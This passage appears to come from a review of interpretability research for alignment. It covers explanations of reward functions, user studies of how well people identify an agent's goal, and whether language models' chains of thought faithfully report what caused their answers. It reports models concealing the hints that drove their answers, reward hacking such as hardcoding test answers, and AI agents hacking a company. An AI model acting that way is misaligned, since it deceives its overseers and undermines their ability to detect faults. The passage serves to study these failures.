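Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. The testers seem to have made no mistakes, evidently because the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward. Real testers would have to judge whether a list of weights expresses what they want, and how well people can read such explanations is a separate question. Under the strict version of the update, one wrong answer could permanently rule out the correct reward. In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues leave guarantees for testers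 of limited accuracy to future work.

### What the loop can miss

The loop can catch some errors about things that never appear in the data. In LavaLand, the training runs contain no lava, but lava is a listed feature, so its weight still appears in every gradient explanation. A tester who sees a weight of zero can object before any agent encounters lava.

A list of reward weights covers only the features that someone chose to include. If a car's reward has no feature for cyclists, the list won't show that they are missing, and the tester may not think of them either. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) instead shows two short runs and the reward for each. If a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a person might guess that the reward discourages swerving. Wehner tested such pairs on a computer model standing in for a person. The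 model learned a good deal about the reward from them, but not all of it.

Another problem is that a learned reward can behave differently outside the training data, as it did with the feeding robot from Tien and colleagues. The right reward increases as the spoon gets closer to the patient's mouth, from either side. In the training runs, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, and the learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved backwards, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

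Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. In simplified form, the correct reward is $-|d|$ and the learned reward is $-d$.

| Position of spoon | Right reward | Learned reward | Gradient of right reward | Gradient of learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | 10 | 1 | −1 |

Any test with the spoon in front of the mouth would give the same explanation for both rewards. A careful tester would approve the wrong reward in every such test, even though the explanations were faithful. REVEALE draws its tests from the training data, so it would probably miss this error unless the data included a spoon behind the head.

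### Tracing a bad answer to people's choices

Listing features is even harder for language models, because their answers can vary in so many ways. Liu and colleagues avoid listing features. They trace a bad answer to human comparisons in the training data, make the reward model unlearn those comparisons, and then tune the language model again.

In one example, a user wants to look professional for an interview at a relaxed coffee shop, and the model recommends soft leggings or high-rise jeans. The method traces this to a comparison in which someone asked for casual trousers and the preferred answer suggested leggings. That preference was reasonable for the original request, but the reward model had applied it to an interview.

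Liu and colleagues tested the method on dialogue and summarisation, using language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. They found that 24–29% of the answers to 500 prompts per task were unsatisfactory. For the smallest model on the dialogue task, they traced the unsatisfactory answers to 1,073 comparisons, or 2.4% of the reward model's training data.

They measured the gains by win rate, the share of new prompts on which a judge preferred the tuned model's answer to the answer the same model gave before reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the smallest model's win rate rose from 68.0% to 78.5% under one training algorithm. Across all the models and algorithms, the gains ranged from 4.1 to 13.3 percentage points. An automatic reward model also showed improvements, but this is weaker evidence because the same reward model had determined which answers were unsatisfactory.

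Liu and colleagues treat these gains as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The gains don't show this without a comparison in which the reward model unlearns the same number of randomly chosen examples. The procedure also gives the language model extra training on the kinds of prompt it had handled badly, which might help even if the explanations were wrong.

In a further experiment without the restriction that protects prompts the model already answered well, the new model beat the old one on 83–92% of the prompts with bad answers but on only 32–51% of all 500 prompts. The altered reward model therefore helped on the prompts with bad answers but did not reflect what people want in general any better. The restriction limited the damage on other prompts.

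### Checking explanations of reward models

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, include the kind of comparison that Liu and colleagues lack. They train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one answer above another, for example because it breaks a process into ordered steps. They check an explanation by adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall.

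Their trained explainers passed both checks only 38–48% of the time, depending on the explainer and the reward model, but the explanations correctly predicted which answer the reward model had preferred 82–92% of the time. Clumsy rewriting may account for some of the failures. Still, the gap suggests that predictive accuracy is a poor way to judge an explanation, since a feature can accompany high scores without causing them.

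He and colleagues then used the explanations to find suspicious preferences, such as for padding or polished language. They added these features to answers that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep scoring the answers people had preferred higher. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on a test of resistance to reward hacking.

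| Reward model | Original | With ordinary data | With targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| Skywork | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |

The targeted data gave the best result each time, so the explanations probably helped. But ordinary data alone accounted for more than half of the improvement in every row. Without this control, a reader would have attributed all of the improvement to the explanations.

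Even an exact breakdown of a score can mislead. The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum, so one can calculate how many points each internal component adds. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared these contributions with the effect on the score of swapping a component's activations between a preferred and a rejected answer. In two widely available reward models, the rank correlations were −0.256 and −0.027. The components that added the most points were not the ones whose replacement changed the score most. Nadaf suggests that other parts of the network compensate for the change.

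People can also search for faults in a reward model without starting from its training data. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran ten open reward models on every word and word fragment in their vocabularies. They found biases towards certain identity groups, which they think may be a side effect of training the models to be harmless. An exhaustive search like this is possible for single words but not for whole answers.

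### From the reward to the agent's behaviour

Even if a tester corrects every error in the reward, the agent may still learn to pursue a different goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Explaining the reward would not reveal this problem, because the reward is correct.

A faulty reward function can also produce good behavior. Michaud and colleagues tested their faulty goal-block reward in a grid with two goals, where its outputs were badly wrong. An agent trained on it still did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The reward was slightly negative while the agent wandered and close to zero when it reached a goal, so the agent still did best by reaching a goal. The same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that made all the goals disappear, because the agent would earn the most reward by going to that object.

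More generally, very different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. One can give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, the additions cancel except for the one for the starting state, which the agent cannot change. The best policy therefore stays the same, although a saliency map of the new reward might look quite different. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) suggest converting a learned reward into a simpler equivalent before anyone tries to read it, and they found that this often makes the reward much easier to understand.

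An error in the reward matters most if training leads the agent to exploit it. The target-reaching robot from Tien and colleagues learned to fold its arm and spin very fast. In the ranked runs, the learned reward had correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach. But those runs contained little evidence that rapid spinning was bad, and spinning earned the agent far more reward than reaching the target. A saliency map showed that the reward increased with the speed of one joint, which explained the spinning.

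It would therefore make sense to train a trial agent in simulation and explain the reward in the situations it reaches, as well as in those from the original data. Anyone watching the robot spin could see that something had gone wrong, but the explanation shows that the fault is in the reward, so the designers know to correct it instead of training the agent for longer.

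## Whether people can tell an agent's goal from an explanation

In the tests of reward correction, a program seems to have stood in for the person reading the explanations. People can misunderstand an accurate explanation, and then it won't help them notice a wrong goal. Few researchers check for this. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. In the paper's own study, 100 people tried to work out an agent's goal from an explanation, and only one of the four kinds of explanation helped much.

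### Four Pacman agents with four goals

In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase her. Eating an energy pill briefly turns the ghosts blue, and while they are blue the player can eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained four agents on this game, each with a different reward function.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost |
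| Survive | +0.5 for each time step without losing a life |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The first three are goals that a sensible player might have. The fourth gives the agent a reason to die as quickly as possible.

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each question gave them a situation from the game and an explanation of what one agent would do in it, and they had to choose the agent's goal from the list of four. Someone who guessed would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation:

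- **A video of a similar situation.** A program finds a moment in the agent's training that resembles the current one and plays what the agent did next.
- **A summary of expected reward.** A chart and a short text describe how much reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 time steps.
- **A description of the next action.** This is a sentence in plain language.
- **A saliency map for the next action.**

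The summary of expected reward requires a change to the agent. A network that estimates long-run reward normally produces one number for each action. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, shows how to split this number into the rewards expected at each future step:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r_t]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+2}]+\dots$$

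The network learns to output the terms separately, and a language model describes them in words. For example, a steady series of small rewards might mean that the agent is about to eat a row of dots.

The last column of the table shows how many of the 100 participants got at least three of the four questions right.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with 3 or 4 right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 |
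| Summary of expected reward | 34.9% | 9 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | about 5 |

There were 400 answers for each kind of explanation. Guessing every time would usually have given an accuracy between about 21% and 29%, so with saliency maps and next-action descriptions, people did no better than guessing. They did better with summaries of expected reward, but mainly because of one goal.

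For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people shown saliency maps was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that such maps can only work if the network relies on the same parts of the screen that people think matter for a given goal. With the videos, people identified the goal most often for the agent that ate energy pills and ghosts (69.3%) and least often for the one that ate dots (about 40%). They often mistook the dot-eating agent for the other one, which is understandable because both move around the maze eating things.

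### The agent trained to lose lives

The result most relevant to alignment is for the agent that was trying to die. People who watched the videos identified its goal in 45 of 100 answers. In another 28 they thought it was after energy pills and ghosts, and in 21 they thought it was trying to survive, so these two sensible goals together received more answers than the correct one. An agent that runs towards a ghost in order to die can easily look as if it is hunting the ghost.

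In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 agents have a wrong goal and 95% of the sound ones look sensible. If the faulty agents look sensible 55% of the time, as this one did, seeing a sensible-looking video lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 6%. This helps a little, but it doesn't justify much confidence in the agent.

The summaries of expected reward did slightly better for this agent, with 50.5% correct, but were close to chance for the other three. Towers and colleagues think people noticed the minus sign, since only this agent expected negative rewards. That clue depends on how the researchers wrote the reward function. They could have produced much the same behaviour by giving the agent +1 for each life lost, because the discount factor makes earlier rewards worth more. All four agents would then have expected positive rewards.

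With the next-action descriptions, people did well only on the agent that was trying to survive, identifying its goal 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, so part of this success came from favouring that answer. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was surviving or eating dots rather than trying to die, although they say this needs more research. The counts support this only weakly. People chose "lose a life" 86 times, fewer than the 100 expected from even guessing, but they chose the sensible goal of eating energy pills and ghosts only 59 times.

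### Confidence and accuracy

Participants also rated their confidence in every answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Confidence | Video | Expected reward | Next action | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
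| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, apart from the five answers at the lowest level, so people could get some idea of when to trust their own judgement. With the next-action descriptions, people were confident or very confident in 220 of 400 answers, but only about 28% of those were right, and the very confident answers were the least accurate.

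With these descriptions, people's confidence did not seem to indicate whether their answers were correct. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but that overstates the pattern, because accuracy was almost identical at the three middle confidence levels and only nine answers were at the lowest.

People's overall ratings were no better a guide to their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding of the next-action descriptions at 3.50 and of the videos at 3.56, although they were 24 percentage points less accurate with the descriptions. They were second most accurate with the summaries of expected reward but gave them the lowest ratings for confidence, ease and understanding. In these ratings, people preferred only the videos, although Towers's thesis describes his explanations as preferred by users.

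*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found a gap between ratings and accuracy. In a study with 20 participants, it compared a familiar flowchart layout with a new way of summarising how several agents coordinate. The new summaries helped participants answer questions about coordination, but participants showed only a limited preference for them.

The Pacman results have several limitations. Each person answered only four questions per method, and some said that the survey or the explanations confused them. The participants were crowd workers, and the survey had no attention checks after its opening comprehension questions. The agents played imperfectly, so people may sometimes have mistaken a clumsy move for evidence of a different goal. Towers and colleagues describe no group that answered without explanations, so we don't know how well people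 would have done from the screen alone. The two most accurate methods also come from Towers's doctoral work, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The success of the videos is also less encouraging than it looks, because they show only what the agent did, which a patient observer of its training could have seen anyway. If the sock robot's family looked up how it had behaved in similar situations during training, every clip would show it taking socks to the basket under the window.

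### Changing the picture until the agent acts differently

Other studies have found that explanations help people more. Some of these studies use counterfactual images. For a state $s$ in which the agent takes action $a$, a counterfactual image is a state $s'$, as similar to $s$ as possible, in which the agent would take a different action $a'$. Suppose the sock robot is turning left. If the smallest change that would make it turn right is to move the window, it is probably seeking the window, and likewise for the basket.

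Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, created such images for Atari games in three steps:

1. One network compresses the frame and learns to leave out whatever reveals the agent's action.
2. A second network learns to redraw the frame from this compressed version and the agent's action probabilities.
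3. To make a counterfactual image, the program changes the probabilities to favour another action and redraws the frame.

The researchers tested the images on two agents that played Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. One agent was normal. The researchers hid the ship's position from the other, but trained it until the two agents' average scores were almost equal.

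Sixty people, none of them machine-learning experts, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought had a malfunction. They then studied explanations of ten moments from each agent's game. Half saw the generated images, and the other half saw real frames in which the agent had taken a different action, chosen from 25 million recorded frames to be as close as possible to the original. Afterwards, everyone saw a chart of their own judgements and answered the question again.

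| Explanation | Chose the flawed agent before | Chose it after | Named the exact flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the exact flaw from the videos alone. Someone guessing would get both the agent and the flaw right 12.5% of the time, so the real frames were hardly useful. The fall from 63% to 47% is a difference of five people and could be due to chance. But both groups had a second attempt and a chart of their judgements, so the improvement in the first group must have come largely from the generated images.

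Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation". They say the real frames were bad explanations because they differed from the original in too many ways. Aliens might appear or disappear, or the game might have restarted. Sometimes the ship also moved, which hid the flaw. The generated images changed less, and the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images, so people could notice that it seemed irrelevant to that agent's choices.

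A later test makes this success more puzzling. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed images made with Olson and colleagues' method back to the same two Space Invaders agents, which switched to the intended action only 17–18% of the time. Most of the images were therefore not true counterfactuals, at least in this test, where the researchers had to give the agents four copies of a single image instead of the usual four successive frames.

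The generated images were mostly wrong about what the agent would do, but they helped people find the fault. The real frames were correct, since the agent had taken another action in them, but they didn't help. People evidently learned from a pattern across ten images rather than from any single one. A single image would probably have misled anyone who used it to predict the agent's next move.

Huber and colleagues developed a more accurate method. They sorted frames by the action the agent took in them and trained a network to convert frames from one group to another, much as such networks can turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. Depending on the agent, 46–70% of the converted frames led it to take the intended action.

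A user study tested the counterfactual images with three Pacman agents, each trained to prioritise something different: eating blue ghosts, eating power pills or avoiding ghosts. Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning a point for each agent they got right. A control group saw the same moments and actions without the counterfactual images.

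| Group | Average score out of 3 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterfactual images | 0.80 | 3.77 |
| Images from the older method | 1.18 | 3.20 |
| Images from the new method | 1.65 | not higher than either group |

The new images doubled the average score, and because this study had a control group, the improvement can be attributed to the images. But people who saw them were no more satisfied than the control group, and those who saw the older images were significantly less satisfied. Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the images takes effort, and some participants complained about visual glitches. A developer who relied on user satisfaction to choose an explanation would therefore have provided none, even though the new images improved scores.

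### How far ahead an explanation looks

In the study by Towers and colleagues, the two methods that describe the agent's future did better than the two that describe only its next action. This makes sense because an agent pursues a goal over many steps. Four Pacman agents with different goals may all turn left at the same junction, so an accurate description of that turn cannot distinguish them.

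*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) offers some further support. People compared explanations of an agent's individual steps in text adventures with a condensed explanation of a whole sequence. Most said the condensed version made the agent's goals easier to understand, but their ratings don't show whether they identified those goals correctly.

Reward decomposition also looks ahead, but it separates future reward by type instead of by time. If $C$ is the set of reward types, the agent learns a separate estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ for each type and chooses the action with the highest total:

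$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose a self-driving car earns rewards for changing lanes, for speed and for being in the right-hand lane. With invented numbers, its estimates might be:

| Action | Changing lanes | Speed | Right-hand lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 1 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Move right | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |

The car speeds up, and the table shows why. Without the reward for speed, moving right would win by 8 to 3.

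In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether charts of these estimates help people understand an agent's priorities. They also tested HIGHLIGHTS, which selects clips of important moments. In the driving task, HIGHLIGHTS ranks moments by the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions, much as VIPER ranks states.

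Septon and colleagues trained four driving agents and three Pacman agents with different priorities. For each agent, participants said which of two rewards it valued more, or whether it valued them equally. The driving study had 127 participants and the Pacman study had 159. Each group saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, presented either as short videos or as still images with charts of the decomposed reward.

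The charts significantly improved accuracy in both studies, while HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman. Combining the two gave no significant overall advantage over the charts alone, though it may have helped with close judgments. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw charts judged this agent correctly 55% of the time when HIGHLIGHTS chose the moments and 44% when the moments were random. For people who saw only videos, the figures were 26% and 18%. The charts did not make people more confident or satisfied than the videos did.

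These gains call for some caution. Septon and colleagues admit that the charts may have suited the task too well, since people could read an agent's preferred reward type almost directly from a chart of reward types. The Pacman result is also somewhat circular, because the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the same estimates that the charts displayed. They could not read the agents' preferences from the reward function, since a maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent may focus on them even if each one is worth little.

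More importantly for alignment, the charts can show only the types of reward that designers put into the reward function. The sock robot's chart would have a bar for socks in the basket but none for the window. If the family moved the basket and the robot still carried a sock to the window, the chart could still show an expected point for the sock.

An explanation also does not always need to show what an agent will do later. Counterfactual images explain a single action, yet they helped people discover that one agent could not see its ship. Comparing nearly identical pictures is a good way to find out what an agent ignores. Showing more of an agent's future seems to help people tell what it is trying to achieve, although Towers and colleagues' summaries of expected reward show that this is not enough if readers find the information hard to interpret.

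### Letting people ask their own questions

In all these studies, someone else decided what the participants would see. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, instead let people search a library of recorded clips. A user chooses from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The system translates these choices into a logical formula and finds clips that match it. For example,

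$$(\text{lane 1}\wedge\text{behind})\wedge F\,\neg\text{behind}\wedge FG\,\text{lane 4}$$

describes a clip in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, is no longer behind one at some point, and ends in lane 4. $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". Users see only the menus. In a first study, people with no training in logic matched queries to clips or descriptions far more often than chance, and in four of the six questions about 90% of them were right.

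In the second study, participants looked for a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students saw two videos of this, learned that the agent was trying to collide with other cars, and suggested what might trigger the behaviour. Eight then used queries to check their ideas, while the other five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS.

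At the start, four of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS included the correct trigger among their guesses, compared with two of the eight who were about to use queries. By the end, only one of the five gave the exact trigger, compared with four of the eight. Three of the HIGHLIGHTS students had replaced the correct answer with one that was only partly right.

Students without queries struggled because they couldn't request a clip that might prove them wrong. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". A student with queries could ask for clips of the car in lane 2 without another car below it, then for clips of it in a different lane with another car below it. If the car drove normally in both, the trigger had to be the combination of being in lane 2 and having another car below. One student began with a completely wrong theory about the speed of other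 cars and still found the answer after several queries.

Six of the eight students who used queries revised their first idea, and six changed their confidence to fit what they had found. But one became more confident in a partial answer, apparently because of confirmation bias. Queries only help if people ask ones that could count against their own theory.

The study is too small to show how large the benefit is, and one of the researchers sat with every student and encouraged them to think aloud. The menus also happened to contain the two facts that made up the trigger. If the trigger had been the colour of the other car, no query could have isolated it. Amitai and colleagues note that the results may not apply to people without the students' background.

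### From understanding a strategy to recognising a wrong goal

Even people who understand an agent's strategy may not recognise that it is the wrong one. Huber and colleagues also asked their participants which of two Pacman agents they would choose to score more points, and which to survive longer. Those who had seen counterfactual images understood the agents' strategies better than the control group did, but chose no better. To choose well, they also had to know the game. An aggressive agent can score far more by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

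A designer would usually know the task better than these participants knew Pacman, but the studies gave participants help that a designer would not have. Towers and colleagues listed the four possible goals, Olson and colleagues told participants that one agent had a malfunction, and Amitai and colleagues told them what the malfunction was. Recognising a goal on a list is much easier than thinking of it, especially if the goal is as strange as reaching the right-hand wall.

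The researchers also gave their Pacman and driving agents different goals by varying their reward functions, so each agent more or less pursued what it had been rewarded for. None of these studies tested an agent like the one in CoinRun, which learned a different goal from the one its reward function described. Such an agent would be much harder to catch if the explanations came from ordinary training levels. Every video would show it reaching the coin, and a chart of its expected rewards would show points for the coin. A network that generates counterfactual images would probably move the coin and the wall together, because they were never apart in its training data. A search for clips with the coin somewhere else would find nothing, but this might at least prompt someone to build such a level and test the agent on it.

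## The written reasoning of language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model can explain itself in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the agents' reasoning to infer their motive (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Such an inference is sound only if the reasoning is faithful.

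### How training on answers produces reasoning

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Nobody has to write this reasoning for them. On a maths problem, the reward can simply be 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $x$ is the question, $c$ the chain of thought and $a$ the answer, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest

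$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(c,a)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[R(x,a)\bigr]$$

One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same question several times. It then scores each attempt against the others:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every word of the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more probable and every word of the wrong attempts less probable. If the correct attempts more often checked a calculation or tried a second approach, the model will do both more often, and its reasoning will grow longer. Writing out the reasoning helps because the network can do only a limited amount of calculation before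 each word, but it can build on what it has already written.

The reward $R(x,a)$ does not include the chain of thought $c$, so two texts that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if only one describes what produced the answer. If the sock robot wrote a commentary as it worked, it would earn one point per sock during training whether it wrote "I am taking the sock to the basket" or "I am taking the sock to the window". This kind of training favours text that helps to produce a right answer, even if the text is not an accurate account of how the answer was produced.

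### Whether models acknowledge a hint

To test whether models report what caused their answers, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, supplied a cause themselves. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models' reasoning acknowledged them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, later repeated the experiment with these steps:

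1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

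In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Suppose someone reads 1,000 answers, of which 100 depend on a hint, and no other answer claims to depend on one. At Claude's rate, 25 of those 100 would acknowledge the hint and 75 would not. That leaves 975 answers with no acknowledgement, so seeing none would lower the chance that an answer depends on a hint only from 10% to 7.7%. Seeing an acknowledgement would show that the answer does depend on one. This fits the study's conclusion, as summarised in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), that reading the reasoning can flag bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

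Training models to reason by reinforcement learning seems to help somewhat. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this specialised reasoning training, mentioned them only 7% of the time. But more of the same training is not a complete solution. In the Anthropic study, rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off early.

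### Rewards that a model can exploit

The researchers also trained models in settings where they could earn reward by following a hint instead of solving the problem. An honest chain of thought would reveal this reward hacking and show the designers that their reward function is flawed. Training made the models use the hints more, but according to Young, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

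*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a similar situation in programming. A model receives faulty code and a few visible tests, and is rewarded for passing the tests. Suppose the code should square any number, but the tests check only that 2 gives 4, 3 gives 9 and 5 gives 25. A program that contains just those three answers will pass, and the model's written reasoning may still describe a careful search for the bug.

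Young takes the 2% figure to suggest that training on outcomes "actively decouples" behaviour from stated reasoning, but the result can be explained without active decoupling. A model can copy a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint, and training doesn't reward it for doing so.

A low rate of acknowledgement is also less of a problem for a designer than for someone who has to judge a single answer. If each hacked answer independently had a 1% chance of acknowledging the hack, a designer who read 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one acknowledgement. One clear acknowledgement may be enough to reveal a fault in the reward, though it would not stop the other 299 answers from reaching users.

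### Repeats on newer models

Young tested 12 models with public weights, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of these cases, but individual rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference between models.

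These results look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both, had an acknowledgement rate of 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young points out that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first study, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His other method searched for keywords such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models.

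| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

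When the models were given the professor's opinion, their reasoning nearly always triggered the second method, but the main judge found that the reasoning relied on that opinion only about half the time. A text can mention an expert's opinion but give a different argument as the reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, although Young says that the ranking of the models is stable across methods.

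Young counts every switch to the hinted answer as using the hint. A model that switched to that answer for an unrelated reason would therefore count as having hidden the hint's influence, so his rates may be somewhat too low.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who sees only the final answer misses most of the evidence. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but it may be partly due to length, since the prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply that just names an option has no room to mention a hint.

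The most worrying result for alignment comes from a smaller study that Young cites. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A shortcut a model learns in training is by definition helpful there, as the coin's fixed position was to the CoinRun agents. If this result holds more widely, models are least likely to mention the kind of influence that leads to a wrong goal.

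### The argument that reasoning is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's behaviour unless someone has verified it. They don't demand a record of every internal calculation. A faithful chain of thought must identify the important causes of an answer and describe correctly how they led to it. They break this down into four conditions:

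- Every step matters, so that replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other cause that the reasoning covers up.
- The reasoning leaves out no important cause.
- The steps follow sound standards, such as the rules of logic.

The last condition, soundness, fits awkwardly with the others because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues themselves say that soundness is not strictly required.

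Their best example of a failure is a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that seemed to arrive at 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. Researchers traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would lead to 4. A reader checking the derivation for signs of a shortcut would have seen only an ordinary arithmetic mistake.

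In other cases, the text contains an error that the model evidently did not rely on. A model may calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16, then use the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues also describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the network, one process used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, while others did the calculation. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one. This example is weaker evidence about chains of thought, because the model did not use that description to reach the answer.

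Barez and colleagues think part of the problem is that these networks process many things in parallel, while a text can follow only one line of argument at a time. A network may also have several routes to the same answer. In one test, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. The step was true and relevant, but this answer did not depend on it.

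They also estimate that, in a sample of 1,000 papers about chain of thought, 217 had methods or safety arguments that depended on it being a true account of the model's reasoning. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. The overall figure is approximate because a language model did most of the sorting, using excerpts.

### Testing whether the reasoning caused the answer

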